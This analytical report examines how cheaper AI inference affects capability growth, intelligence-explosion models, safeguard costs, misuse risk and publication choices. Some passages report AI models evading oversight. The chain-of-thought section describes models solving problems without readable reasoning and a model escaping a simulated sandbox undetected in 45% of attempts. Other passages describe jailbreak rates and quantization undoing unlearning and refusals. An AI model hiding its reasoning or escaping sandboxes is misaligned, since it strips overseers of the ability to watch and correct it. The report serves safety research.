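None of these studies isolates the effect of making an unchanged model cheaper to run. If such savings accounted for half of the threefold yearly gain on a logarithmic scale, the cost of running the same model would fall by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, each year. A model that gains 18 points from a tenfold larger budget, as in AISI's cyber example, would then gain about 4 points a year on a fixed budget from these savings alone.

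## Whether cheaper inference speeds up the building of stronger models

AI companies run their own models to produce training data, teach newer models and do research. Cheaper inference can therefore help them build stronger models, even when it comes from speculative decoding, which doesn't change the current model's answers. How much it helps depends on how much of the work of building a model consists of running existing ones.

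### Generating attempts in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning alternates between generating attempts at tasks, which is inference, and updating the model. Generation is slow because the model writes one token at a time, whereas the training software can process a finished attempt all at once.

Let *f* be the share of a run's time that goes into generating attempts, and let *s* be the factor by which generation gets faster. The whole run then becomes faster by a factor of

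1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

If generation takes 70% of the run's time and becomes twice as fast, the whole run becomes 1/(0.3 + 0.35), or about 1.54, times as fast. Even instant generation couldn't make the run more than about 3.3 times as fast, because the other 30% of the work would remain. If generation takes only 50% of the time, doubling its speed makes the run 1.33 times as fast. The 70% is an assumption, and the true share depends on how long the attempts are and how much other work has to happen between them.

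*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes generation as a persistent bottleneck because a few attempts take far longer than the rest, and the chips can sit idle while they finish. DeepSeek now starts new attempts as old ones end. Once enough have finished, it pauses the rest, updates the model, and lets the new version continue them from the saved KV cache. This keeps the chips busy, but short attempts finish first and dominate the early training data, so DeepSeek can discard some of them. Parts of a long attempt may also come from an outdated version of the model, so DeepSeek ignores tokens that are too old.

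Some efficiency methods create a similar mismatch. When a quantized copy of the model generates the attempts, they come from a slightly different model than the one being trained. Exact speculative decoding avoids this because it preserves the probability of every attempt. But it works best when chips have spare arithmetic capacity, which DeepSeek's scheduling reduces.

A smaller KV cache can also make new kinds of training practical. DeepSeek found that allowing attempts of up to a million tokens kept improving the model on very long tasks. With an older design like Llama-3-70B's, the cache for a single attempt of that length would fill several chips. V4.1-Flash solved 30% of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 3.0, while V4-Flash solved 7.6%. Most of that improvement can't be due to the cache, since DeepSeek attributes essentially all its gains in the late stages of training to better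 tasks and training environments. But it is hard to train a model on million-token tasks unless the cache is small enough to make attempts of that length practical.

Other parts of training don't get faster. Agents in training also run programs, and DeepSeek needed millions of isolated environments at once to run them. A test suite that takes ten minutes will still take ten minutes, however fast the model generates text. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict existing text, involves no generation. If pretraining takes as long as the reinforcement learning run in the example, making that run 1.54 times as fast makes the two stages together only 1.21 times as fast.

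### Models that teach their successors

Developers also use models to create training tasks for other models. To turn a public software project into a training task, DeepSeek has one agent check that the project runs and choose something to build. Another agent sets up the environment and the tests. Several more attempt the task, an inspector agent looks for errors and ways to cheat, and a repair agent fixes what the inspector finds. Almost every step is inference, and all of it happens before the model in training attempts the task.

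Cheaper inference lets developers afford solutions to harder problems. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, a correct solution costs *c*/*p* on average. Halving *c* therefore lets a developer collect solutions to problems that the model solves half as often, at the same price per solution. This works only if a checker can identify the correct attempts.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, describes how a developer could go much further by repeatedly spending computation to make a model stronger and then training a new model to match the result. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero worked this way:

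1. The initial model looked at a position and estimated which moves were good and who would win. It knew nothing about Go, so its first estimates were random.
2. In games against itself, the program consulted the model thousands of times per move to search through possible continuations. This amplification produced a much stronger but much more expensive player.
3. The developers trained the model to predict the moves that the search favoured and the winners of the games. Ord calls this step distillation. The resulting model played better than before without any search.
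4. They used the improved model to guide the next round of searches, and so on.

After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten the world champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to none. Its rating eventually reached 5,185, while the best humans were rated in the low 3,000s. Without any search, the final model was rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional.

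This process turns capability at a fixed budget into peak capability. Search makes the current model play better but takes a lot of compute. Distillation puts some of that skill into the next model, which then becomes the starting point for more search. A method that halves the compute needed for search doesn't change the current model's moves, but it allows the same compute to generate twice as many games for the next model to learn from.

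Ord doubts that the same process will work as well for language models. It might level off quickly, need ever larger models, take too long per round, or require years of engineering. It might also work only in fields like mathematics and programming. Go suits the process unusually well because every game has a clear winner.

DeepSeek's training partly resembles AlphaGo Zero's. In the last stage, V4.1-Flash writes answers and learns to match the token probabilities of more than 40 teacher models, many of them specialists in particular fields. This combines the teachers' skills in one model, but it lacks the long series of rounds in AlphaGo Zero's training, where each round started from a stronger player.

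### Agents that do AI research

Cheaper inference also gives a lab more research labour for the same money. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median member of its research staff used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. In total, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), puts the median at $2,400 a day, which would come to $600,000 per researcher over 250 working days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users spent up to $23,000 a day.

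At that level of spending, halving the cost of inference would save a lot of money or pay for twice as much agent work. OpenAI's experience in August suggests that a company would put much of the freed capacity back into research. New security rules restricted work on Astra, its most advanced model at the time, and the computing power for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of what Astra had lost. OpenAI concluded that under new controls, computing power "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses within the research enterprise". Chips freed by a better KV cache should be redirected in the same way.

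It is less clear how much the extra labour speeds up progress. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person than ever, but the company had more chips too. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these measures suggest, because the tasks hardest to automate become the bottleneck.

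Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in the progress of its models, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

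A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). The October finding deserves more weight because it is based on measurements, but it may already be out of date.

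### Efficiency and capability in an intelligence explosion

AI progress could speed itself up if AI does enough of the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models a software intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. Earlier models usually treated research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers could always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, since no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than the person who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

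The model therefore separates capability from efficiency. Capability, *α*, is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency, *ν*, is how much research a unit of inference computing power produces on those tasks. If a company has *L* human researchers and *Z* units of computing power to run agents, its AI workforce is *X* = *νZ*, measured in human researchers. Every kind of task is necessary, and a number *σ* between 0 and 1 describes how well extra work on one can make up for too little work on another. Research output *R* then has two ceilings:

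*R* ≤ *L* + *X*

*R* ≤ *L* / (1 − *α*)^(1/(1 − *σ*))

A company's chips limit its research output. If it has 100 researchers and can run agents equal to another 100, its output can at most double, however many new tasks the agents learn to do. The tasks that only people can do also limit output. If *σ* is 0.61, Tadepalli's main value, and half of all tasks are automated, output can't exceed about 6 times what the people would produce alone, even if inference were free. With 80% automated, the limit is about 62 times.

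Better AI raises both ceilings, but new ideas also get harder to find. Let *A* be the level of AI technology. It grows at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *δR*^*λ* *A*^(1 − *β*),

where *δ* is a constant, *λ* is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and a larger *β* means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. When *A* rises by 1%, efficiency rises by *η*% and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by *μ*%. An explosion happens only if

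*λη*/*β* > 1 and *λμ*/((1 − *σ*)*β*) > 1.

Each ratio is a return on research, meaning the number of times a ceiling (or, for efficiency, the AI workforce *X*) doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If the return is above 1, each round of progress provides more than enough research effort for the next. If either return stays below 1, growth eventually slows, however high the other is.

Tadepalli estimates the return to efficiency by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort. For the growth rate of efficiency, Tadepalli takes a weighted average, giving half the weight to Gundlach and colleagues' finding that better algorithms cut the price of a fixed result about threefold a year, and the other half to three estimates from research on training. The average is 0.92 on a logarithmic scale, or about 2.5-fold a year. Research effort is measured by staff numbers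 at leading AI companies, which grew at a rate of 0.86, or about 2.4-fold a year, so the return is 0.92/0.86 = 1.07.

Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizons, the lengths of tasks that agents can complete half the time. These have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software rather than more training compute, and estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research that only people could do before. These estimates give a much higher return. To account for uncertainty, the paper also reports 200,000 random draws from the plausible values of each input.

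| | Main estimate | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Return to capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too uncertain. The more robust result is that efficiency has the lower return in 80% of the draws, so it is the likely bottleneck. Efficiency's growth rate is also the largest source of uncertainty. None of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Tadepalli concludes that governments wanting to slow frontier AI could prioritize slowing efficiency growth. At the main estimate, lowering the return to efficiency by about 6% would prevent an explosion in the model.

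This is the strongest support in the recent literature for the view that efficiency drives AI progress, but Tadepalli's "efficiency" is much broader than inference efficiency research. It includes smaller models that match larger ones, and also improved performance on tasks AI could already do, which most people would call a gain in capability. If methods that make an unchanged model cheaper to run account for only a tenth of the total, removing them would lower the main estimate from 1.07 to 0.96, just below the threshold. But the interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, which is too wide for that drop to be decisive.

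Under the model, any single discovery is also little reason to worry. A one-time halving of inference costs doubles the AI workforce but doesn't change either return, so it could make an explosion happen sooner but couldn't cause one. An explosion would require researchers to keep finding further savings faster than the savings get harder to find.

### How experiments limit the loop

Tadepalli leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. Researchers usually have to train models with a new training method to find out whether it works, so doubling the number of agents and ideas may only double the wait for chips. Tadepalli calls this constraint one of the biggest potential obstacles to an explosion. When the paper counts experiment computing power as a research input, effort grows at a rate of 1.15 instead of 0.86, and the return to efficiency falls to 0.80.

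The obstacle is less serious if labour can replace experiments. Tadepalli cites two estimates of this by Whitfill and Wu. Labour could replace computing power fairly easily when they counted all the computing power used for research, but not at all when they counted only experiments at the scale of the largest models.

Even in the second case, cheaper inference helps somewhat, because agents and experiments use the same chips. Suppose a company uses 50 of its 100 chips to run agents and 50 for experiments, and needs both in fixed proportion. If the same agents then need half as many chips, the company can use 33 chips for agents and 67 for experiments, which gives it a third more of each without buying more chips. If agents needed no chips, it could put all 100 into experiments and at most double its output. The limit is higher if the experiments themselves involve a lot of inference, as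 tests of reinforcement learning methods do.

### Whether agents can do efficiency research

The feedback loop would be faster if AI agents could find the efficiency gains themselves, and there are good reasons to expect them to. An agent that rewrites the code for reading a KV cache can keep the model fixed, check that the outputs match and time the result, which may take minutes on a few chips. An agent testing a new training method has to train a model and evaluate it, and a gain in a small model may disappear in a large one. Quick, automatic checks also make it easier to train agents to do efficiency work. Methods that change the output, such as quantization, are harder to check because a loss of quality may appear only on certain tasks.

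OpenAI's agents have so far done poorly at writing code for inference. Udinmwen reported that they failed 75% of the assignments that involved it, though they succeeded at 79% of those to monitor training runs. Failure matters less when a company can check the agents' answers and throw away the bad attempts. But being able to check an answer doesn't make it easy to find, and some of the tasks are probably beyond the agents however often they try.

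Public records don't show an acceleration either. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examines the history of several optimisation problems, including nanoGPT and CIFAR-10, two long-running contests to train a small model to a set standard as fast as possible. AI contributed to some of the records in both, but as of August 2026 neither showed a clear change in pace, though mathematics and the discovery of software vulnerabilities did. This is puzzling because a team reported in January that a simple AI system beat the best known result on all five optimisation problems it tried.

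These contests measure training speed, and companies keep much of their best inference code private. An outside assessment can only partly overcome that secrecy. Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

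## Whether safety work gains more than misuse does

Differential technological development means favouring work that helps defenders more than attackers, and cheaper inference helps both. A company can check more of its model's answers, and a criminal can make more attempts at breaking into a network. So far, defenders seem to have gained most from research that makes particular safeguards cheaper. People who misuse models probably gain most from methods that let them run strong models on their own hardware, where no company checks the output.

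### The cost of checking answers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are an unusually well-documented example of an expensive safeguard that became cheap. These models read users' requests and Claude's answers and block material that could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised computing costs by 23.7% and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

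*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates the cost of running its classifiers from the average length of requests and answers in 1,000 exchanges sampled from real Claude traffic. Epoch AI put Anthropic's 2025 inference spending at $2.7 billion, and an extra 23.7% on all of it would have come to about $640 million.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps Anthropic took to reduce the compute its classifiers use. In the table, a weakness counts as serious if an attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions.

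| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

In the third system, a small classifier reads everything and passes about 10% of exchanges to a larger one that costs three times as much to run. The system costs about 43% as much as using the larger classifier on everything (1/3 + 0.10).

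The final system replaces the small classifier with a probe, a weighted sum of numbers that Claude already computes while it writes. For a 27-billion-parameter model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. Because the probe takes almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of exchanges, the compute required falls from 0.43 to about 0.055, a further factor of eight. Anthropic puts the final overhead at roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic.

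The most expensive system cost 43 times as much as the cheapest. Basing the larger classifier on a newer model and running it more efficiently cut the cost about threefold, and general efficiency research could have contributed to that part. The remaining factor of about 14 came from design choices that make screening cheaper without making Claude's own answers cheaper.

Another limitation of general savings is that they make answers and checks cheaper by the same factor, so a company that rejects a safeguard for adding 24% to the bill will still face a 24% addition afterwards. Once the overhead is down to 1%, reducing it further saves little.

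The improvement in cost is more certain than the improvement in protection. Testers found one serious weakness in the final system in about 198,000 attempts. At the first generation's rate, they would have expected to find 3.7, but they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Anthropic describes the refusal rate as 87% lower, but that is relative to the 0.38% in the first paper. The rate is just under a third lower than the 0.073% in the table.

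Monitoring agents is harder, because the monitor has to read long records of the agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* lists monitoring of full records, including the model's written reasoning, among the protections for the company's internal use of Astra. For this kind of work, the cost of inference could well determine how much a company checks.

Even so, efficiency gains rarely benefit safety work alone. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) describes a chip for the small models that work alongside a large one, including those that screen prompts and answers for safety. The chip has not been built, but in simulations it runs a safety classifier in a millisecond or less, 38 to 39 times faster than Nvidia's B300, a general-purpose AI chip. The same chip can also run agents and draft tokens for speculative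 decoding, which speeds up large open-weight models by as much as 6.6 times for a single user.

Unlike agents, monitors mostly read text rather than generate it. Anthropic's original output classifiers generate no tokens, so speculative decoding doesn't help them, but reusing the KV cache helps a lot. Cunningham and colleagues say this reuse makes it feasible to check an answer repeatedly as Claude writes it, because the classifier doesn't have to reread the conversation each time.

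### Testing, interpretability and access to large models

People who test models for dangerous abilities need to know what a determined attacker could get out of them, so they should spend about as much on each task as the attacker would. AISI's runs of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each. At that price, a suite of 200 tasks with ten attempts at each would cost $20,000 per model, or $200,000 for ten models. That is affordable for a government institute but a lot for a university group, and halving the cost of inference would halve the bill for either.

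Time can limit safety testing more than money does. A news summary on thenote.app reports that outside testers sometimes get only days with a model before its release, and that computing costs increasingly limit what they can test. If a model writes 100 tokens a second, an attempt that outputs a million tokens takes 2.8 hours. Speculative decoding, with the 2.8-fold speedup from the earlier example, would cut that to one hour without affecting the results.

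But attackers get the same discount on inference. Suppose a tester can spend $10 on each task and a criminal can spend $1,000 on one. If the price per token halves, both can buy twice as many tokens, and the criminal still gets 100 times as many as the tester. The tester can match the criminal's results only when extra tokens stop helping, and in AISI's hacking exercises all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

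Attackers may also benefit more than defenders from extra tokens. In *Beyond Success Rate*, extra tokens helped with hacking but not meaningfully with investigating attacks. That was only one comparison, and defenders can also use a model's hacking ability to find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

Interpretability researchers study how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour. Companies that sell access to a model normally return only text, so outside researchers usually have to run an open-weight model themselves, and the memory they have available limits which models they can study. At 16 bits per parameter, DeepSeek's V4-Pro would take up 3.2 TB, the memory of 40 H100s. At 4 bits it takes up about 800 GB, the memory of ten.

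Speed matters less to interpretability researchers. If they study text that already exists, the model can process all of it together, as it does in prefill, so speculative decoding saves nothing. Quantization helps a great deal, but it changes the model slightly, so a researcher who finds a mechanism in the quantized model should check that the original has it too.

Reducing the memory a model needs helps academics much more than it helps the big developers' own safety teams, which already have the chips. It helps anyone else who downloads the model as much as it helps academics.

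### How fast frontier ability reaches home computers

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models able to run on a single top-end gaming GPU matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI has acknowledged that the benchmarks it used may overstate the abilities of small models. But even if the real delay is twice as long, strong models reach private hardware fairly soon.

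The safeguards with the best results depend on a company controlling users' access to the model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines 20 ways to govern AI while it is running, such as monitoring and enforcement, and finds that the technical basis for 15 of them is already in commercial use. Many of them become less effective when people run models on their own machines. Someone who has a model's parameters can also train away its built-in safeguards, although outside controls, such as those on a platform the person uses, may still work.

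Price often doesn't stop a criminal who has a single task, since $10 buys 50 million tokens. The provider's classifiers and the chance that the company will close the account are bigger obstacles, and a further fall in token prices wouldn't change either. Memory savings can let the same model run on a private computer, which removes both obstacles, so they seem more worrying for misuse than time savings.

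Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that small budgets will increasingly catch up with large ones. Their starting point is an estimated relationship between training compute *C*, in FLOP, and a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

loss = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

A lower loss is better, and no amount of compute brings it below 1.7. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining gap, so each one lowers the loss by less than the one before.

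They assume that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation each year and that better algorithms make each unit of computation 2.8 times as useful. Someone with a fixed budget therefore gains a factor of 3.9 a year. The leading developers also increase their spending 3.57-fold, so they gain a factor of 14. If both start with *C*₀, the gap between them after *t* years is

1070 × *C*₀^(−0.155) × (3.9^(−0.155*t*) − 14^(−0.155*t*)).

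With a starting budget of $1,000, or about 10²⁰ FLOP, the gap grows to 0.20 after 3.3 years and then shrinks to about 0.09 after ten years. It shrinks because the leaders have less left to gain, even though they keep increasing their spending. With an older estimate of the exponent, 0.057 instead of 0.155, the gap would keep growing for nearly three times as long.

People who only want to run a model catch up much faster. The paper assumes that running costs fall ninefold a year, so a fixed budget can run a model nine times larger each year. Developers usually train larger models on proportionally more text, so a model nine times larger takes 81 times the compute to train. The leaders' training compute grows only fivefold a year, leaving aside the better algorithms that both sides share.

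By this arithmetic, a fixed running budget gains on the leaders whenever costs fall by more than √5, or about 2.2-fold, a year. *The Price of Progress* estimates a 5- to 10-fold annual fall, well above that threshold. But if the four techniques accounted for half of a fivefold fall, measured on a logarithmic scale, costs would fall only about 2.2-fold a year without them, which is right at the threshold. Efficiency research could therefore plausibly have a large effect on how soon small budgets catch up, though nobody knows its actual share of the fall in costs.

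The evidence for the argument is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best model overall with the best one priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and found that the gap had narrowed greatly. But scores on such a test bunch together near the top, and a price per token doesn't show how many tokens each model used. When they compared models by size, a rough stand-in for training budget, the gap was constant or even growing. They are also unsure whether the argument holds for models trained by reinforcement learning or on their own output, as most leading models now are, because such models can learn things that aren't in human text.

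If the argument is right, a company's safeguards protect the public from a given level of AI ability only for a limited time. Defenders can use that time to fix vulnerable software or tighten controls on dangerous materials, and faster progress in efficiency shortens it. The same progress lets a university study abilities that only a few companies had a year earlier. Whether the added risk or the added research matters more depends on the ability. Wide access to models that write software is mostly good, but the harm from one person making a biological weapon could outweigh the benefit of a great many useful studies.

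### What quantization does to safeguards

Rounding a model's parameters to fewer bits, called quantization, can damage its safety training, though moderate quantization often does little harm. In *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), Hong, Duan and colleagues tested three leading models with five compression methods on eight aspects of trustworthiness, including fairness, privacy and resistance to misleading inputs. Models at 4 bits largely kept the trustworthiness of the originals, and moderate quantization even improved a few aspects, but trustworthiness dropped significantly at 3 bits. Removing half of a model's parameters did more harm than 4-bit quantization.

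The KV cache seems more sensitive to compression. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* finds that some models' refusals fail with a 4-bit cache. A safety test run with the uncompressed cache would miss this.

Unlearning means training a model to forget particular material, such as copyrighted books or dangerous knowledge. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured how much of that material models still knew after unlearning. With methods designed to protect the model's other abilities, models retained an average of 21% at full precision and 83% after ordinary 4-bit quantization.

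Rounding explains the difference. Unlearning methods make small changes to the parameters, because large ones would damage the rest of the model's knowledge. In the earlier quantization example, where the scale was 0.1, the computer stored 0.12 as 0.1. If unlearning had changed that parameter to 0.09, the computer would still have stored 0.1, and the change would have been lost. With 8 bits, the steps between stored values are much smaller, so more of the changes survive.

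The knowledge was still recoverable from the changed parameters, so quantization didn't teach the model anything. The test at full precision gave false reassurance. The finding helps safety researchers, who can now check whether an unlearning method survives compression. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also proposed making larger changes to a selected part of the model, so that rounding would be less likely to undo them.

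Companies can manage these problems in models they run themselves, because they can test the exact version they serve. The problems are worse for open-weight models, since the developer doesn't control how people will compress them. If compression removes refusals, that probably makes little difference to a determined attacker, who could train them away anyway. Undoing unlearning is more serious, because developers may release a model openly partly because they believe unlearning removed dangerous knowledge, and many ordinary users will quantize the model just to fit it on their hardware.

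### Shorter and hidden reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from most of the leading AI companies and AISI, calls this a unique opportunity for AI safety, because the reasoning may reveal that a model intends to misbehave before it does. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability more broadly, as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it works as intended.

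Longer reasoning is easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad behaviour it catches by the share of good behaviour it leaves alone. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad and wrongly flags 5% of the good scores 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. Across 24 test environments, monitors that could read the reasoning did better than those that saw only actions or final outputs, and longer, more detailed reasoning made models easier to supervise, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Publishes Framework Showing Chain‑of‑Thought Monitoring Bests Output‑Only Oversight*. A developer can therefore use more compute to get better oversight, by letting the model write more.

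Efficiency research can help or hinder monitoring of a model's reasoning, depending on whether it lowers the price per token or the number of tokens. Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning per problem at $10 per million tokens, which costs 10 cents. If speculative decoding or a smaller cache halves the price per token, the same reasoning costs 5 cents, and the developer has less reason to shorten it. But if the developer trains the model to solve the problem in 100 tokens, the cost falls by 99% and the monitor has almost nothing to read.

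Models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that GPT-6 Astra, without any written reasoning, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model tested earlier had solved problems that would take such a student more than about 6 minutes.

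A separate test with a wider range of tasks suggests the same. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the task length at which Astra succeeds half the time without written reasoning is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same group had predicted that models would reach 30 minutes only by the end of the decade.

If monitors can't rely on a model's reasoning, they have to judge it by its actions, and this works less well than it used to. AISI had models try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor read only their actions. In the least protected version, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. This excludes the 64% of test runs in which the model refused to try, and AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards turned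 off. The monitor still caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complex actions.

The search for cheaper inference probably didn't cause much of this. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without writing their reasoning down when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some design changes also help. Developers want better prediction anyway. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also make a model better at controlling what its written reasoning contains.

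Efficiency could matter more through its effect on model design. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer. Such a model passes each token through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation per token without storing more parameters. If looping quadruples the compute per token but lets the model write a tenth as many tokens, the operator uses 60% less compute and the monitor has 90% less text to read. Savings like this give developers an incentive to choose looped designs, but neither OpenAI's study nor AISI's shows that anyone has chosen a design for this reason.

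Developers could decline savings that make a model's reasoning harder to read. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that developers might forgo a slight gain in capability if it made the reasoning much harder to read. The same principle should apply to a slight reduction in cost.

None of the four main techniques requires a model to write less or hide its reasoning. To the extent that they lower the price of each token, they make readable reasoning cheaper, so in this respect they probably help safety a little. Research on shorter reasoning, however, deserves more suspicion than its modest effect on benchmark scores suggests.

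### Ranking the four techniques

The table ranks the techniques by how far their benefits favour safety work over misuse, from most to least. The order is a judgement, because researchers have measured the techniques' side effects but not how much attackers and defenders each gain from them.

| Technique | Proved or measured | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Speculative decoding | Under the exact rule, every answer keeps its probability, so refusals and written reasoning stay the same | Speeds up safety tests and doesn't help large models fit on small computers, but does little for classifiers that only read |
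| 2. Shrinking the KV cache | Reusing the cache makes it affordable to check answers as Claude writes them; storing it at 4 bits can break refusals | Helps monitors that read long records about as much as the agents that produce them |
| 3. Sparse experts | The design cuts arithmetic far more than memory, and also makes training cheaper | Keeps the largest models in data centres, where companies can monitor them, but helps developers build stronger ones |
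| 4. Quantization | Cuts memory about fourfold at 4 bits; raised the share of "forgotten" material that models retained from 21% to 83% | Helps academics most of all, and also anyone who wants to avoid a company's safeguards |

Speculative decoding comes first mainly because it does no damage, and it hardly counts as safety research. It works best when a chip serves few users, so a criminal with a private computer may get a larger speedup than a company that runs full batches. But the criminal must already have a computer with enough memory to hold the model.

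Whether quantization or sparse experts ranks last depends on which risk a person fears most. Quantization ranks last here because this section compares safety gains with misuse, and quantization does the most to put strong models beyond any company's control. Someone who worries mainly about developers building superintelligence too soon should probably rank sparse experts last, since those developers have plenty of memory and would readily use the saved compute for a larger training run.

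## Whether safety organizations should publish efficiency work

A safety organization with an idea for running models more cheaply has to decide whether to develop it, whether to use it and whether to publish it. The risks of each depend a lot on what the organization does.

A nonprofit that only tests other people's models does almost no harm by using a smaller KV cache on its own computers. It can run more tests for the same money, and nobody builds a stronger model as a result. Almost any harm would come from publishing the method. But a company like Anthropic can use the compute it saves for more reinforcement learning and more research agents, even if it keeps the method secret. Anthropic's policy of generally not publishing capabilities research limits how much it helps competitors, but doesn't slow Anthropic itself.

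Developing an efficiency method takes staff time whether or not the method is published. A small safety group that wants to make inference more efficient in general can usually wait for a company's method and copy it. It has a better reason to develop its own if companies have little reason to build what it needs, such as a way to check for rare dangerous behaviour with less compute.

### How long companies would otherwise wait

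A paper speeds companies up only if they would otherwise have gone without the method for a while. Once a method is public, they can copy it very quickly. At the end of June 2026, DeepSeek released DSpark, the drafter for speculative decoding that it later used in V4.1-Flash. *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. It makes DeepSeek's production models generate text more than 50% faster, according to *DeepSeek's DSpark Gains Velocity*, and up to 85% faster, according to *Faster AI, lower costs* (Jiang, 2026). DeepSeek first trains the drafter without changing the main model's parameters, as *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* explains, so other developers can add one to a model they already have.

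Other developers began using DSpark almost at once. Price's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-DSpark* offers a version for two to four workstation graphics cards, using software dated 27 June. It generates text 15–25% faster than with the model's original drafter. On 6 July, LMSYS's *DSpark in SGLang* (2026) announced support in SGLang, a free program for serving models, for both DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. By late July, Novita AI's *Scaling Kimi Inference with DSpark Speculative Decoding in vLLM* reported speed-ups on the Kimi models made by Moonshot AI, a DeepSeek competitor.

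In August, vLLM (2026), another free serving program, added a feature that uses DSpark's confidence estimates to decide how much of each draft to check. On V4-Pro, the first token of a seven-token draft passes the check more than 70% of the time, but the last passes less than 10% of the time, so a busy operator can save a lot of computation by checking only part of each draft.

None of this shows how long competitors would have needed to find DSpark themselves, but a case from the same month gives a hint. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI engineers told colleagues in June they had found a way to more than halve the cost of inference. When they applied it to ChatGPT for visitors without an account, the number of Nvidia chips needed fell at one point to a couple of hundred. Those visitors probably account for little of ChatGPT's use, and The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly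 cut response costs for guest ChatGPT users* notes that the saving may not carry over to the full product.

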